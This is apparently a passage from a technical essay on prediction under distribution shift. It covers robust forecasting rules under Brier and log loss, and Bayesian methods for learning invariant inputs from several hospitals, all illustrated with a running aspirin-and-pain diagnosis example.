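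In the running example, suppose that from 0% to 5% of patients whose A differs from D have no pain. The robust Brier forecast that D differs from A then rises from 0 to 0.076 for patients without pain, and from 0.586 to 0.609 for those with pain. The next table gives the worst loss over all policies. Each rule is the robust one for the loss in its column.

| Rule designed for | Brier loss, true rate 0% | Brier loss, true rate 5% | Log loss, true rate 0% | Log loss, true rate 5% |
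|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rate of exactly 0% | 0.343 | 0.426 | 0.481 | Infinite |
| Any rate from 0% to 5% | 0.376 | 0.376 | 0.551 | 0.551 |

Widening the range raises the worst-case Brier loss by 0.033 if the original figure was right and lowers it by 0.050 if the true rate is 5%. Under log loss, some widening is essential, and forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 are worth avoiding even when the source data seem to support them. If the modeller also lets the share of patients with pain vary between 45% and 55% when A equals D, the Brier guarantee rises to 0.396, still well below 0.5.

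A confidence interval covers only sampling error at the source. If P(Z | A, D) may differ at the target, the range has to be wider, and we can't tell from the source sample how much wider. Differences between several source hospitals are one guide. Jin and colleagues found that visible shifts in the inputs can help to predict hidden shifts in the outcome, which suggests also widening the range more for a target whose patients look very different from those at the source.

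### Learning invariances from several hospitals

A modeller with labelled data from several hospitals can also try to learn which relations are invariant. In *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) treat the invariant set of inputs as an unknown with a prior distribution. Their model, Bayesian Invariant Prediction, assumes that the input distribution differs between hospitals and that, for some set S of inputs, P(D | S) is the same at all of them.

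For each candidate S, the model compares a forecast fitted to each hospital separately with one fitted to all the hospitals together. The posterior probability of S is

P(S | data) ∝ P(S) · Π [g(d | s) / pₕ(d | s)]

The product is over all patients, where s is a patient's values for the inputs in S, pₕ is the conditional distribution at that patient's hospital, and g is the pooled conditional distribution. If S is invariant, pₕ and g are the same and every ratio is 1. Otherwise, g fits worse than pₕ, and the product tends to shrink as more patients arrive.

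Suppose two hospitals have α = 0.9 and α = 0.7, and the candidate is aspirin use alone. D differs from A with probability 0.1 at the first hospital, 0.3 at the second, and 0.2 in the pooled data. With 100 patients from each hospital, the data typically lower the odds of this candidate, compared with using no inputs, by a factor of about 650. If the second hospital had α = 0.8, the factor would be only about 7. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that if exactly one set is invariant, the posterior concentrates on it as data accumulate, and does so faster when the hospitals differ more.

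An older method, invariant causal prediction, tests every candidate set of inputs and keeps only the inputs that appear in all the sets that pass. It is so cautious that it often keeps none. The Bayesian version gives each set a probability. An exact calculation has to go through 2ᵖ sets for p inputs, so Wu and colleagues also developed an approximation. On gene data with 6,169 features, it was more accurate than the existing methods, which first had to screen out most of the features.

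For the aspirin problem, this method should return the empty set, which gives only the prevalence forecast. The robust rule instead needs P(Z | A, D), the distribution of pain given aspirin use and diagnosis, to be invariant. A modeller could compute the same type of ratio for this distribution. If that ratio stayed close to 1 while the ratio for aspirin use given diagnosis fell, the hospitals' records would support van Ommen's assumptions.

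Zhang, Shen and Zhang (2026), in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression*, model the unstable inputs as well. For a numerical outcome y, they assume that

y = Σ bⱼ · xⱼ + noise, for the invariant inputs

xⱼ = constant + cⱼₑ · y + noise, for each of the others

where e marks the environment. The coefficients b are the same everywhere, while c may differ between environments. The prior makes the two explanations compete. Each input has a switch that either allows b and sets every c to zero, or the reverse. An input whose relation to the outcome varies across environments will tend to need separate coefficients, so the variation itself helps to show which inputs are unstable.

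With enough data, the method finds the true invariant set and its coefficients, provided that omitting an invariant input and adding an unstable one each have effects that differ between environments. If some inputs are unrelated to the outcome, several sets are equally valid, and a further selection step finds the smallest. To keep the computation manageable, the fitted model also assumes that the unstable inputs are unrelated to the invariant ones once the outcome is known.

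Zhang and colleagues want to find the mechanism that produces the label, so they exclude the label's effects even when these are stable. That makes sense for science but can make predictions worse. In the ten-cause example from Jalaldoust and colleagues, the best input was a stable effect of the label, which this rule would exclude.

### Changes that no source has made

Neither Bayesian method can detect an instability that doesn't appear in the source data. If every source hospital had α = 0.9, P(D | A, Z) would be the same at all of them, and no amount of their data would be evidence against using both inputs. A modeller who took this as proof of invariance would end up using the source predictor, which has a loss of 1.339 after a reversal.

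The skin cancer example of Kostin and colleagues shows that partial variation can mislead too. Suppose there are two sources, and only the first cause is distributed differently between them. Every set of inputs that contains this cause then passes the invariance test, and invariant causal prediction returns that cause alone. If the second cause shifts by t in the target, this predictor has a squared error of 2 + t², compared with 1/3 + t²/9 for the predictor that uses all inputs.

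Data from many hospitals give some protection. If P(Z | A, D) is the same at ten of them, the chance that the target is the exception is at most 1 in 11, by the same argument as for limits on α. That argument does not apply if the modeller knows of a relevant difference, such as a new formulation of aspirin that relieves pain better.
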